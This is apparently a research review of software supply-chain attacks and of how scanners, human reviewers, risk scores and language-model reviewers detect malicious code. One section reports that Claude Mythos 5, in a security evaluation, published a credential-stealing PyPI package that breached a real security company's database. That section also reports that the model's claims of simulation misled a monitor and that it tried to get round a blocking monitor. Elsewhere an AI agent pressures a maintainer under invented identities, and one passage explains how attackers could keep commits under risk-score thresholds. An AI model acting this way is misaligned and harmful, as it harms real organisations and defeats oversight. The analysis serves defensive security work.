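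Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by chance while measuring the speed of the PostgreSQL database. Freund noticed that failed remote logins were using a lot of processor time. A login attempt took about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund also remembered odd errors from a memory-checking tool, traced the delay to the compression library, and published the discovery on 29 March.

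By then the backdoored releases had been available for about five weeks. They had reached test and development editions of Debian, Fedora and other distributions, but not the stable editions that most servers run. Nobody has confirmed that the attacker used the backdoor. If Freund had not noticed the delay, the backdoor would probably have reached many more servers with the next stable releases.

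### tj-actions: old versions that ran new code

In March 2025 an attacker reached thousands of projects, without changing their repositories, through `tj-actions/changed-files`, a component that lists which files a change affects. More than 23,000 repositories used it in GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running tests, builds and releases automatically.

A project usually specifies the version of such a component by a tag, for example `v45`. A tag is a label that points to a commit, and anyone with write access to the component can move it. On 14 March the attacker used a stolen access token to point nearly all of the component's tags at one malicious commit, so even projects that specified a years-old version ran the malicious code. Projects that specified a commit by its hash were mostly unaffected, because a hash always refers to the same commit.

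The malicious code read passwords and tokens from the build machine's memory and printed them, lightly encoded, in the job's log. Anyone can read the logs of a public project, so the attacker did not need a server to receive the data.

A scanner that examined the malicious commit would have found a strong sign of concealment, because the code decoded a long string and ran the result. But the commit was not on any branch of the component's repository, so a check limited to pull requests or the main branch would have missed it. Projects that used the component had no diff to review, because their own files still specified `v45`.

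StepSecurity, a company that monitors build jobs, noticed the attack when jobs began connecting to an internet address that was unusual for them. Its tool could detect this without judging whether the code was malicious. GitHub took the component offline on 15 March, about a day after the attack began.

The damage was smaller than one would expect from the number of users. The security company Endor Labs counted 218 repositories that had leaked secrets, many of them tokens that expired within a day. The last stage of the attack lasted one day, but Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the attack back to a token stolen from another project in late 2024. It concluded that the attacker had first targeted a project of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, which reported no damage.

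### ChainDrop: a malicious release with valid provenance

The ChainDrop worm began to spread on 4 August 2026, after attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a storage library with around 127 million weekly npm downloads. According to an Aikido analysis cited in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026), the attackers pushed malicious files straight to the main branch and immediately released a new version.

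The malicious versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of which source and build process produced a package. They got it in the same way as any honest release:

1. The attacker, using the maintainer's account, adds files to the main branch and starts a release.
2. GitHub Actions runs the project's release job on the new commit.
3. GitHub gives the job a short-lived digital identity, which specifies the repository, the job's instructions and the commit.
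4. The job uses this identity to obtain a signature on a record that links those details to the hash of the finished package.
5. npm checks the signature and publishes the package with the record attached.

The provenance record was accurate, because the package did come from the project's repository and GitHub's machines did build it. The attackers did not need to forge a signature, since provenance does not cover who was using the maintainer's account or what the new files were for.

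The malicious files were in both the package and its source, so comparing the two would not have exposed them. The code's behaviour was more revealing, because it searched the computer for Amazon, Stripe and Slack credentials, which a storage library has no reason to do. The worm's search methods were also familiar from earlier Shai-Hulud worms, and Katie Paxton-Fear of the security company Semgrep said that the attackers' approach was nothing new. The attackers pushed directly to the main branch, so nobody had to approve a pull request. npm had begun scanning packages before publication the previous month, but its scan did not keep the infected ones off the registry.

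The worm used stolen npm and GitHub tokens to infect other packages. By the next morning, researchers had counted more than 430 infected packages, including some associated with the delivery company Deliveroo and the software company Qlik. Microsoft published an analysis on the first day, so someone noticed the worm within hours. Muncaster does not say who noticed first or when npm removed the infected versions. The worm kept publishing new versions, so each was available for a different period.

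The stolen credentials went to a public GitHub repository, but the attackers had encrypted them, so other criminals could not simply read them as they could the ones in the tj-actions logs.

The infected packages together normally had two billion installs a month, but the attack exposed only projects that fetched the new version while the malware was available. Many projects pin their dependencies, meaning that they keep installing the version they already use. PyPI (2026) estimated that 40–50% of installs of LiteLLM, a Python package that attackers compromised earlier that year, fetched the latest version. The share for keyv may be very different. But keyv averages 127 million downloads a week, or about 12,600 a minute, so even if only 1% fetched the newest version, about 126 installations a minute would be exposed.

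### MALFEX: three years of little-used packages

Arghire reported that MALFEX, a campaign of eight npm packages, began in August 2023 but became public only in October 2026. The attackers published their own packages, so they did not need to take over an account or win a maintainer's trust.

No maintainer of an existing project had any reason to review these packages, so finding them was left to npm, outside scanners and the people who installed them. A scanner that passes a package on the day of publication might flag it a year later, after someone has written a better rule, but only if the registry or an outside researcher scans the package again.

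Few people were in a position to notice strange behaviour, because the eight packages together had only roughly 35 downloads a day (40,000 over about 38 months). Freund found the XZ Utils backdoor through its effects because it had reached a machine whose performance he was measuring closely. An obscure package is much less likely to reach someone like that, so low popularity limits the harm it does but also helps it stay hidden.

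With so few downloads a day, automated copying could account for much of the total. But one of the remaining downloads could have been on a company's build server, where a single stolen credential might give an attacker broad access.

### The package that Claude Mythos 5 published

Claude Mythos 5 published its package on 18 July 2026, during an exercise in which it had to break into a fictional company. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the model found setup instructions telling the company's developers to install a package that did not exist on PyPI. If the model registered that name, the company's machines would probably install whatever it uploaded.

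PyPI requires an email address, and the model spent most of the session trying to get an account. It eventually used a disposable email service that PyPI had not blocked. Early on, it had considered that publishing the package would be a real attack if the internet was real, but decided that its environment was simulated.

OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a package called `mlflow-ui`. The package posed as part of MLflow, a popular tool for managing machine-learning projects, but contained no user interface. During installation it collected information about the machine, including any passwords and keys in the machine's settings, and sent it all to an outside address. It then downloaded and ran a second program. A scanner could have flagged that the package sent private data over the network, that it downloaded and ran new code, or that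 its behaviour didn't match its description.

#### How long it was available

Anthropic wrote in July that the package was online for roughly one hour, and in September that PyPI removed it within an hour. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* and McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real* also give about an hour, but both summarise Anthropic's July report, so they are not independent evidence.

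The period in which people could easily install the package was probably even shorter. The journalist Hakan checked PyPI's public log and reported in *Edition 14* (2026) that PyPI had quarantined the package within 18 minutes of publication. Anthropic may have counted the time until PyPI deleted it.

The log also helps to establish who noticed. It puts the package's creation at 11:27 UTC. OSV published its entry for the package at 11:43, and the quarantine followed by about 11:45. That order suggests that a report from outside PyPI triggered the quarantine. PyPI says reports from a pool of trusted reporters carry extra weight and can trigger a quarantine automatically. This would reconcile Anthropic's statement that PyPI's own systems removed the package with Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), an Austrian news story that credits a security expert in Vienna with discovering it.

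The first report of the LiteLLM attack took longer, coming 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour 12 minutes after that. LiteLLM averages about 1,700 installs a minute, so a delay of that length matters far more than it would for a little-known package.

#### How the package compromised a scanner

Fifteen systems ran `mlflow-ui`. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies, whose scanners install new packages in a sandbox to see what they do. One of these sandboxes gave the model a way into the company that ran it.

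The scanner installed the package as part of its routine. Installing a Python package can run code in the package, so the malware started immediately. It searched the scanner's machine and sent what it found to a collection point the model had set up. The stolen data included working credentials belonging to the security company, which the model then used to get into the company's live database.

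Dynamic analysis requires a scanner to run suspicious code, so running the package was not a mistake. The danger came from giving the malware access to real credentials and a connection for sending them out. Anthropic thinks the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Cutting the connection would have contained the theft, but it can also hide what a package does, because malware that cannot reach its server may do nothing. Decoy credentials, which look real but give no access to anything, partly avoid this trade-off.

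Finding the package did not expose the break-in. Anthropic discovered it only after 23 July, when it began reviewing 141,006 test runs because OpenAI had disclosed a similar incident. The review found break-ins at three organisations in separate tests. Anthropic notified the affected organisations on 27 July, nine days after the package appeared, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos, warns that access to privileged systems like these can lead to a much wider compromise.

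No ordinary user is known to have run the package. Hakan found 19 downloads through Python's standard installer that day, slightly more than the 15 systems, perhaps because some scanners fetched more than one of the three versions. The genuine MLflow had 778,243 downloads on the same day. Hakan calculates that the fake package would have stolen about 7,800 sets of credentials if it had accounted for 1% of those downloads. That share seems far too high for a new package with a different name.

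#### What a monitor could have seen

Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the model while it was preparing the attack. One monitor, which reviews sessions after they happen, flagged about 1% of the model's actions. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to classify the actions as harmless. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%. A scanner that relies on a package's description has a similar weakness, because the attacker writes the description.

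A different monitor checks each action before the model carries it out. Anthropic found that it would have blocked 66% of the actions in this session. In a limited number of reruns, the model often tried to get round these blocks, but only with simple changes, and the monitor usually blocked it again.

### What gave each attack away

| Attack | Way in | First notice | Time available | Known harm |
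|---|---|---|---|---|
| XZ Utils | Attacker became a maintainer | Freund investigated slow logins | About five weeks | Backdoor in test editions of Linux; no confirmed use |
| tj-actions | Stolen token; version tags moved | StepSecurity saw an unexpected connection | About a day | 218 repositories leaked secrets |
| ChainDrop | Maintainer's GitHub account taken over | Within hours; first finder unclear | Varied by package | Credentials stolen; over 430 packages infected |
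| MALFEX | New packages | Public report in October 2026 | Up to three years | 40,000 downloads; number of victims unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 package | New package under an unused name | Outside report, apparently within 16 minutes | Under an hour; quarantined within 18 minutes | 15 systems ran it; one company's database accessed |

Code scanning probably found the Mythos 5 package, because 16 minutes left little time for anyone to notice harm and trace it back. Freund found the XZ Utils attack, and StepSecurity the tj-actions attack, by noticing their effects. ChainDrop could have been found either way. Security companies inspect new npm releases and had analysed the worm by the next morning, but a developer might have noticed it first. The age and download count of the MALFEX packages do not show how they were found.

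Nobody knows how many attacks went unnoticed, so these cases don't show that scanners catch one or two attacks in five. A registry's count of catches has the same limitation. Suppose scanners stop 95 of 100 attacks, users notice four and one stays hidden. Now suppose scanners stop none of the 100, users notice the same four and 96 stay hidden. If journalists ignored the attacks that scanners had stopped, the news would carry the same four stories in both cases, although the scanners' recall is 95% in the first and zero in the second.

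Journalists ignore most malware records. The OSV entry for `mlflow-ui` was public from 18 July, but for weeks it was one record among many. The package became news because an AI had written it and broken into a company. If a person had uploaded the same code and gained nothing from it, the package would probably have been quarantined just as quickly, with only a database entry to show for it.

Crediting whoever finds an attack first also hides whether others would have found it later. Once Freund had disclosed the XZ Utils backdoor, nobody could learn whether a scanner would have caught it a month later. OSV lists Amazon Inspector as a second source for `mlflow-ui`, but Amazon's records date from ten days after the first report, when the package was already known to be malicious. They therefore do not show whether Amazon's tool would have found it unaided.

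Reported cases also make attacks look shorter than they are, because an attack enters the list only once someone has found it. A list compiled in September 2026 would have left out MALFEX, although its first package was already three years old. Among the other four attacks, the longest known exposure was five weeks, for XZ Utils. Today's list also leaves out any attack that no one has found yet.

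## Human reviewers and the choice of which commits they read

The stray full stop that disabled Landlock in XZ Utils was visible to anyone who read the diff. Experiments on code review give some idea of how often developers notice such things, although the experiments used the kind of flaw that programmers introduce by mistake.

### What reviewers find in a short diff

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, a Java change of about 140 lines to review online. The change managed employees' holidays, and each participant saw a version with one of two flaws. One version allowed SQL injection, where the program pastes a user's text into a database command, so the user can enter their own commands. The other let users gain by entering a negative number.

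Both flaws come from trusting the user's input, but 52 of 80 reviewers (65%) found the SQL injection and only 14 of 66 (21%) found the missing check for negative numbers. SQL injection is a textbook vulnerability, and many reviewers recognised it on sight. The researchers then told everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, but not what it was. Another 20 reviewers found the flaw in their code, and 60 never did. The code also contained an ordinary bug, and some reviewers who missed the negative-number flaw said they had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability.

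Reviewers are much better at finding security problems if someone asks them at the start to look for them. Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues tested this in *Less is More* (2022) with 150 people and a 160-line change that registers website users. The code wrote passwords to an error log and protected stored passwords with MD5, an outdated method.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found MD5 |
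|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 46% | 68% |

The checklists made no significant difference, even the short one that pointed to the right kinds of problem. The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the password in the log worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake.

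Reviewers mostly think about things other than security unless prompted. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* cites a finding that only about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the project behind Google's browser, concern possible security flaws. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) found that most developers do not immediately mention security when describing what they look for in a review.

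In an earlier experiment, 30 hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known flaws. None found all seven, and the more experienced reviewers were not necessarily more accurate. Reviewers who reported more real flaws also tended to report more false ones.

All these figures come from people who agreed to take part in a study. In the 2022 experiment, 150 of the 522 people who opened the link produced usable reviews, so the participants were probably keener than the average busy reviewer. Each reviewed only one change, so the experiment doesn't show whether an instruction to look for security problems still works after many reviews.

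### Why planted flaws may be harder or easier to find

The researchers wanted flaws that a competent reviewer could find, and for the 2022 experiment they checked that two security engineers could find both. An attacker would choose flaws that reviewers are likely to miss, and the gap between 65% and 21% for two versions of the same mistake suggests how much that choice could help. Reviewers may well miss planted flaws more often than these accidental ones.

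Openly malicious code could be easier to spot than a missing security check, which occurs in code that has a good reason to exist. A reviewer who sees code that uploads private files in a change to a date formatter can ask why it is there without knowing anything about security.

The participants also knew nothing about the author. In real projects, reviewers' trust in an author can affect how thoroughly they check the work, according to research cited in *Anomalicious* (Gonzalez, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021). An attacker can earn that trust, as Jia Tan did, or steal a trusted account.

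Curl's reviewers missed a look-alike letter in a web address, but in another real attempt, a maintainer refused to accept malicious code despite pressure from an AI agent. Two cases are too few to estimate how often reviewers catch such attempts.

The largest difference between the two experiments by Braz's team and ordinary code review may be how often a problem appears. Every change in the experiments contained a vulnerability, while a maintainer may review code for years without seeing a malicious commit.

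### Rare attacks are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Hacking The Human* (Sawyer and Hancock, 2018) tested this in a simulated office job where participants handled 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Accuracy fell roughly with the logarithm of the attack rate, so each halving of the rate lowered accuracy by about the same amount.

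According to *A Survey on Human and Personality Vulnerability Assessment in Cyber-security* (2021), the participants were 30 undergraduates who knew the study was about phishing but not how many attacks to expect. At a 1% attack rate, each saw only three attacks, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Its direction is less uncertain, because Sarno and Neider (2021), in *So Many Phish, So Little Time*, also found that people became worse at telling phishing from legitimate email when phishing was rare, although their participants were close to guessing throughout.

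Studies of X-ray baggage screening help explain the effect. When threats are rare, people demand more evidence before they report one, and they decide sooner that a bag is safe, as *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes. They also look at fewer of the objects in each bag. In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, people found 58% of targets when half the images contained one, but 40% when a tenth did. Their false alarm rate also fell, from about 2% to 0.4%.

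Demanding more evidence is a sensible way to avoid false alarms when nearly everything is harmless, but it is a poor policy when one miss does far more harm than many false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites studies that found this habit in radiologists and airport security officers, so training does not eliminate it.

Reading code is different from scanning a picture, so these percentages don't apply directly to commits. But malicious commits probably make up far less than 1% of the total, and a good scanner makes them rarer still among the commits it lets through to a reviewer. By making attacks rarer, better automation leaves people less able to catch those that remain, an effect Sawyer and Hancock call the prevalence paradox.

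One remedy is to show people more targets. In a baggage experiment that Chen and Howe describe, 2% of the ordinary images contained a target. The researchers inserted short blocks in which half the images contained one, and told participants after each image in these blocks whether they had been right. Participants then missed targets no more often in the ordinary images than in the inserted blocks. But they also raised more false alarms, and in other studies the benefit wore off after a few dozen images.

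*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports similar success on a platform where people label medical images. Of the images that needed labels, 20% showed cancerous cells. People missed fewer of these when half of the practice images did too, rather than 20%.

A software project could do the same with harmless test commits that imitate attacks, if it had a safeguard to keep them from being released. The test commits would have to resemble real attacks. In the baggage research, frequent exposure to tools helped people find a rare tool, but frequent exposure to water bottles did not help them find a rare gun.

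### Signals for choosing what to read

A project that can't read every commit closely can score each one and read the highest-scoring ones. Most of the signals in the score describe the circumstances of a change and can be computed without understanding the code.

| Signal | Attack that fits it |
|---|---|
| The author has little history in the project | An AI agent pressed for approval under invented identities |
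| The change touches sensitive files, such as settings or compiled programs | XZ Utils: the hidden program was in binary test files |
| It alters build or release scripts | XZ Utils: one build file disabled Landlock |
| It adds a dependency | event-stream: a new dependency contained a backdoor |
| Its size or timing is unusual for the author or project | Octopus Scanner: several infected commits were unusually large for their authors |
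| Nobody reviewed it before it was merged | ChainDrop: the attackers pushed straight to the main branch |

The test of Anomalicious, a tool designed to find malicious commits, included the event-stream package and Octopus Scanner. The owner of event-stream had given extra privileges to a contributor, who added a backdoor when the package had 1.9 million downloads a week. Octopus Scanner is malware that spreads by altering the build files of Java projects.

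### How well Anomalicious found malicious commits

Anomalicious uses only a project's history and data about its contributors. It applies up to seven rules to each commit. Some check whether the commit touches sensitive files, whether its author has changed those files before, and whether its size is more than two standard deviations from the average. Another checks whether the author is trusted, based on factors such as the age of the account and the share of their pull requests that the project rejected. The tool flags any commit that breaks a large enough share of the rules.

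Gonzalez and colleagues found 15 repositories with a known malicious commit, and the tool flagged that commit in eight of them (53%). The results for each repository add up to 114 flagged commits out of 2,347, or just under 5%. A reviewer who read only those would have seen about half of the known malicious commits.

That is probably optimistic. The same malware, Octopus Scanner, had infected 13 of the 15 repositories, most of them tiny, and the researchers chose the tool's settings by trying several on the same 15. They call the results preliminary.

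In another test, on 100 npm projects with no known malicious commits, the tool flagged less than 1% of commits in 56 projects and less than 5% in all but one. But a commit had to break half of the rules to be flagged in this test, compared with a third in the test that gave 53% recall. The low false-alarm rates therefore may not hold at the setting that achieved that recall. The malicious event-stream commit broke only two rules, for sensitive files and unusual size, so the stricter setting would probably have missed it.

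Trust in the author was a weak signal. Anomalicious rated the author as trusted for all seven commits it missed and for six of the eight it caught.

Harmless maintenance also triggers the other signals. The tool flagged 34 commits in Angular.js, a popular web framework, and most of them changed development tools or dependencies. The researchers found that the tool's reports contained too little information about a change's purpose for a maintainer to decide what to do.

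### Scores that predict accidents

Large companies have put more work into predicting accidents. Meta's Diff Risk Score estimates how likely a change is to cause a severe incident for users, such as an outage. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a version that combines about a dozen facts about the change, including the number of files, earlier incidents in the same folder and how many changes the author has made before. The paper compares this version with language models that read the code itself, using 181,052 harmless changes and 305 that caused incidents.

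| Changes held back | Incidents caught by the original score | Incidents caught by the best language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% |

Random selection would catch 5%, 10% and 50% of incidents. The language model's top 5% contained roughly one incident for every 113 changes, so holding back that group would still delay a lot of harmless code. The score seems to have improved since. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of catching 60% of incidents in the riskiest 10% of changes.

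Amazon's Prime Video has built a similar score. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) describes its data, which includes 149 commits that caused outages and 2,831 that did not. *DRS-OSS* (2025) offers an open-source tool that other projects can use to decide which changes need more review.

A score trained on accidents may rank attacks badly. Stealing passwords causes no outage, so a successful theft may never appear among the training examples. An inexperienced author is more likely to break something by accident, but an attacker who takes over a senior engineer's account inherits a long record of successful changes. Some signals should still help, since a change to a critical service matters whether the harm is deliberate or accidental.

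### Fifty commits out of a thousand

Suppose a team receives 1,000 commits, one of them malicious, and has time to read 50 closely. If it picks them at random, it has a 5% chance of reading the malicious one. If it instead reads the 50 with the highest suspicion scores, and the scoring method places 60% of malicious commits in the top 5%, the chance is 60%, or 12 times as high.

A reviewer who reads a malicious commit may not recognise the attack, so the last column of the table assumes that reviewers recognise half of the malicious commits they read. People did roughly that well in the 2022 experiment after being told to look for security problems. The two Meta rows also assume that the score ranks attacks as well as it ranked accidents.

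| How the team chooses 50 commits | Malicious commit is among them | Reviewer recognises it |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 5% | 2.5% |
| Meta's original score | 18.7% | 9% |
| Meta's best language model in 2024 | 26.2% | 13% |
| The score in this example | 60% | 30% |

So even a score more than twice as good as Meta's best result in 2024 leaves a 70% chance that the attack gets through. Under these assumptions, training reviewers to recognise every attack they read would double the figures in the last column, but could not raise them above those in the middle column.

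One malicious commit in 1,000 is also far more than most projects would see. At the earlier rate of one in 100,000, the team would go through 100 such batches for each attack, reading 5,000 commits for a 60% chance that the malicious one was among them. Random selection would require reading 60,000 commits for the same chance.

### When attackers know the signals

The 60% figure applies to attackers who ignore the score. If attackers learn what it measures and keep their malicious commits out of the top 5%, the chance that the team reads those commits falls to zero, which is worse than random selection. Open-source projects are especially vulnerable because their history is public and anyone can run a public scoring tool on a commit before submitting it.

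Some signals are much harder to avoid than others. An attacker can largely control the size and timing of a commit, but a trusted history takes months of useful work or a stolen account. An attack that needs a new dependency or an altered build script has to change the file where the project records it, so a score that weights these files heavily is harder to evade than one that relies on size.

A low score can also let a commit skip human review. Meta now uses the Diff Risk Score, with other checks, to let some changes into its code this way, partly because AI tools have increased the volume of code faster than people can read it. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest risk qualify, but the limit is 50% for some approved AI tasks.

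Adams and colleagues report that changes reviewed this way cause production incidents at one-fiftieth of the rate of other changes. Meta chose these changes for their low risk, so much of the difference is expected, and the figure measures accidents rather than attacks. An attacker who learned to write changes that score low could place malicious code in the group that nobody reads.

For changes written by people, Meta uses other checks besides the score. Its system excludes changes to open-source code, to code covered by financial-reporting law and to anything that requires additional review. The author must meet requirements for role and experience, which would stop a newcomer but perhaps not someone using a senior engineer's account. A language model also reads each change and can refuse approval.

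### Random audits

A team can reserve some of its reading time for commits chosen at random, which no attacker can predict. Suppose that instead of reading the 50 highest-scoring commits out of 1,000, it reads the top 40 and a random 10 of the other 960. If an attacker keeps a malicious commit's score low enough to stay out of the top 50, the chance that someone reads it rises from zero to about 1%. For attackers who ignore the score, that chance falls from 60% to about 48%, assuming the 60% of attacks in the top 50 are spread evenly.

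Audits are more likely to catch an attack that needs many commits. If each commit has a 1% chance of being read, the chance that at least one of ten malicious commits is read is about 10%. If the team chose all 50 of the commits it reads at random, that chance would be about 40%. Either figure roughly halves if the reviewer recognises only half of the malicious commits they read. An audit can also take place after a merge, when it delays no one but may still catch the attack before a release.

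Random audits are less useful for measuring what the score misses. If a team audits 1,000 low-scoring commits and correctly finds all of them harmless, it can be about 95% confident that fewer than three in 1,000 low-scoring commits are malicious. If the true rate is one in 100,000, that limit is 300 times too high. The team would learn more from test commits that imitate attacks, because it would know how many there were and could count how many the score ranked highly and how many the reviewers noticed.

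### Second approval for critical files

A project can also require a second person to approve any change to its build scripts, release settings or dependency list. This rule applies whatever the change's score, so an attacker who needs to change one of those files can't avoid the second approval by keeping the score below a threshold.

The second reader may help less than expected. Chen and Howe cite evidence that when one person misses a rare target, a second tends to miss it too. Epping and colleagues analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous cells in images, 10% of which showed one. On average the students missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and a majority vote of seven students did slightly worse, since voting helps only if each voter is right more often than not.

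Unlike a vote, a rule requiring two approvals lets a single objection stop a change. If two reviewers each miss 51% of attacks, 26% get past both when their misses are independent, and 51% when they miss exactly the same attacks. The real rate is probably between these, and may be nearer 51% if the second reviewer knows that a trusted colleague has already approved the change.

A second reviewer may not need to understand the code to catch a commit made from a stolen account. If keyv had required approval from another maintainer before the ChainDrop attack, that maintainer could have asked the supposed author about the malicious files and learned that the author had never seen them. The rule would have to apply to administrators too, or an attacker with an administrator's account could switch it off.

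An insider is harder to stop with commit review. A second maintainer of XZ Utils might have noticed the stray full stop in the build file, but the altered script that unpacked the backdoor was only in the release archive, so no one reviewing commits would have seen it. In the tj-actions attack, the malicious commit was not on any branch, so a rule for merging into the main branch would not have applied. Many small projects also have only one active maintainer, as XZ Utils did before Jia Tan joined.

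## Language models tested as reviewers of code changes

A language-model reviewer is a large language model that reads code changes and reports problems. It can read all of 1,000 commits, including those missed by a team that can read only 50. Companies such as Datadog already use these reviewers to look for malicious pull requests. Their value depends on how often they recognise an attack, which researchers have measured by planting attacks in copies of real projects.

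### What the model receives

The simplest reviewer receives only the diff. That is enough if the added lines are harmful in themselves, like code that opens a reverse shell, but not if the harm comes from how new lines interact with old ones. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. One change required tables to be numbered in a new way, but a piece of older code still used the old numbering. That code was not in the diff, so a reviewer could find the mismatch only by opening other files.

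Many reviewers are now agents that can open any file in the project. Some can also read its history, which helps when the meaning of a change depends on earlier ones. Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026), in *PRWeaver*, ran three reviewing tools with and without access to the history. The tools detected 55%, 65% and 56% of planted attacks with access, compared with 44%, 61% and 52% without it.

Reviewers usually also receive the author's description of the change. Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, report that the review tools PR-Agent and CodeRabbit both pass it to the model. The model can then compare what the change does with what it is meant to do, much as IntelGuard does for packages. However, an attacker's description may be false.

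### How many planted attacks the models caught

*PRWeaver* contains 208 attacks on ten open-source projects, nearly all of them Python web software. An AI agent wrote the attacks, which do things like weaken a login check or let someone misuse a gift card. The researchers kept an attack only if a test program could exploit it and the project's own tests still passed. They counted it as detected only if the reviewer identified what it made possible.

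The table gives the results when a single pull request contained the whole attack.

| Reviewing tool | Model | Attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCodeReview | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 42% |
| OpenCodeReview | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56% |
| Copilot Code Review | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 61% |
| Copilot Code Review | GPT-5.4 mini | 64% |
| Claude Code | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 67% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% |

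Detection fell when the attacks were better disguised.

The detection rate depends on the tool as well as the model. Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 56% of the attacks in one tool and 67% in another, because the tools give it different instructions and different ways to explore the project. The benchmark does not measure false alarms, so its results are not enough to judge which of the six systems would be practical for a busy team.

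These rates are already dated, because most of the models are small and cheap, and all are weaker than the best public models of December 2026. Yang and colleagues tested newer models in October 2026, but on accidental flaws. They collected 265 real changes that had introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL, and gave each agent the diff, the commit message and the project's files, but not the project's history.

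The eight models found between 32.5% and 78.1% of the flaws. Grok 4.6, GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 each found about three in four, with no statistically significant difference between them. These four also found about half of the flaws that few other models found, while the other four found at most one in five. Opus 5.5 also judged the answers, including its own, but a second model agreed with 96.9% of its verdicts on the reports that contained findings.

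The second test used stronger models on much larger programs, written in C, C++ and Rust, so the similar top scores (79% and 78%) do not mean that planted and accidental flaws are equally easy to find.

Different models tend to miss the same flaws. All eight models missed the same 23 of the 265 flaws. If the four best had each missed a quarter of the flaws independently, all four would have missed only about one (¼ × ¼ × ¼ × ¼ = 1/256).

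Specialised security tools did not reliably help. OpenAI's Codex Security found 8.3 percentage points fewer of the flaws than the same model in OpenAI's ordinary coding tool, mostly because it more often reported nothing. Anthropic's Defending Code found 7.7 points more on the tasks it completed, but it cost more and produced more reports to read.

### Seeing a line and judging what it is for

A reviewer can miss an attack by never looking at the relevant line or by misreading it. Better search helps only with the first problem. In 68% of the misses that Yang and colleagues recorded, the agent reported a different problem in a file that contained the flaw, often in the same function. Agents also often gave nearly the same warning about a change after its flaw had been repaired, which suggests that they were reacting to the kind of code rather than to the mistake in it.

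One of the *PRWeaver* attacks is a clearer case of misjudgement, because the reviewer had all the information it needed. The attack changed two settings in a "trust this browser" feature so that a stolen login cookie would still work after the user reset their password. The reviewer described both settings correctly but called them deliberate compromises between security and convenience, and did not flag them. A human reviewer could make the same mistake, since developers do make such compromises.

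A test that scores only the verdict can hide this weakness, because a model may give the right verdict for the wrong reason. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (2026) therefore scores the verdict and the reason separately on 89 malicious and 50 harmless pull requests. Yang and colleagues cite its finding that reviewers often block a malicious change without identifying the flaw in it. The verdict still stops the attack if someone acts on it, but a maintainer who checks a wrong explanation and finds nothing may merge the change.

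*Mind the Gap* (Ryan, Erfan and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison for whole Python packages. It asked 13 models whether a package was malicious, and then which of 47 warning signs its code contained, such as running a system command or installing a hidden program. Both tasks were scored with F1, a combination of precision and recall that equals 1 only if the model makes no mistakes.

GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, averaged 0.99 on the first task, while the 13 models together averaged only 0.57. On the second task, GPT-4.1 averaged 0.44. The best average on that task was 0.54, by Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta.

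The 0.99 rests on very little evidence. To save money, the researchers used only 10 malicious and 93 harmless packages for this task, and no harmless package was longer than 260 lines. A scanner that catches 70% of malware would catch all ten about 3% of the time. Raising no false alarms on 93 packages is also compatible with a 3% false-positive rate, which would mean about 900 false alarms on the example day at npm.

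A scanner that flagged all 103 packages in this small sample would have an F1 score of 0.18. When the researchers included worked examples in the instructions, every model except GPT-4.1 scored between 0.14 and 0.22, so those 12 models were about as useful as a scanner that flags everything.

Ryan and colleagues interpret the gap between the two tasks as a sign of shallow understanding, but this is only partly convincing. Picking the right labels from a list of 47 is harder than answering yes or no, and a model can understand a line but choose a similar label. The researchers read 100 of Llama 3.3's explanations and found 83 correct and 6 partly correct.

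The models were best at recognising commands that start another program, which look much the same wherever they appear. They almost never identified code that runs silently when a program loads the package, a kind of code that ordinary packages also contain. Llama 3.3 treated addresses from a privacy-focused email service as suspicious, and in one package it flagged a standard label for software that runs on Windows.

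### How much code to show

Giving a model the whole project leaves nothing out, but it is expensive, and the model may overlook a few harmful lines among thousands of harmless ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) first tested this approach in *MALTOTAL* on 250 malicious projects in five languages, using the model DeepSeek-V3.

| What the model received | Projects too large to process | Malicious projects missed |
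|---|---|---|
| The whole project | 25.2% | 4.1% |
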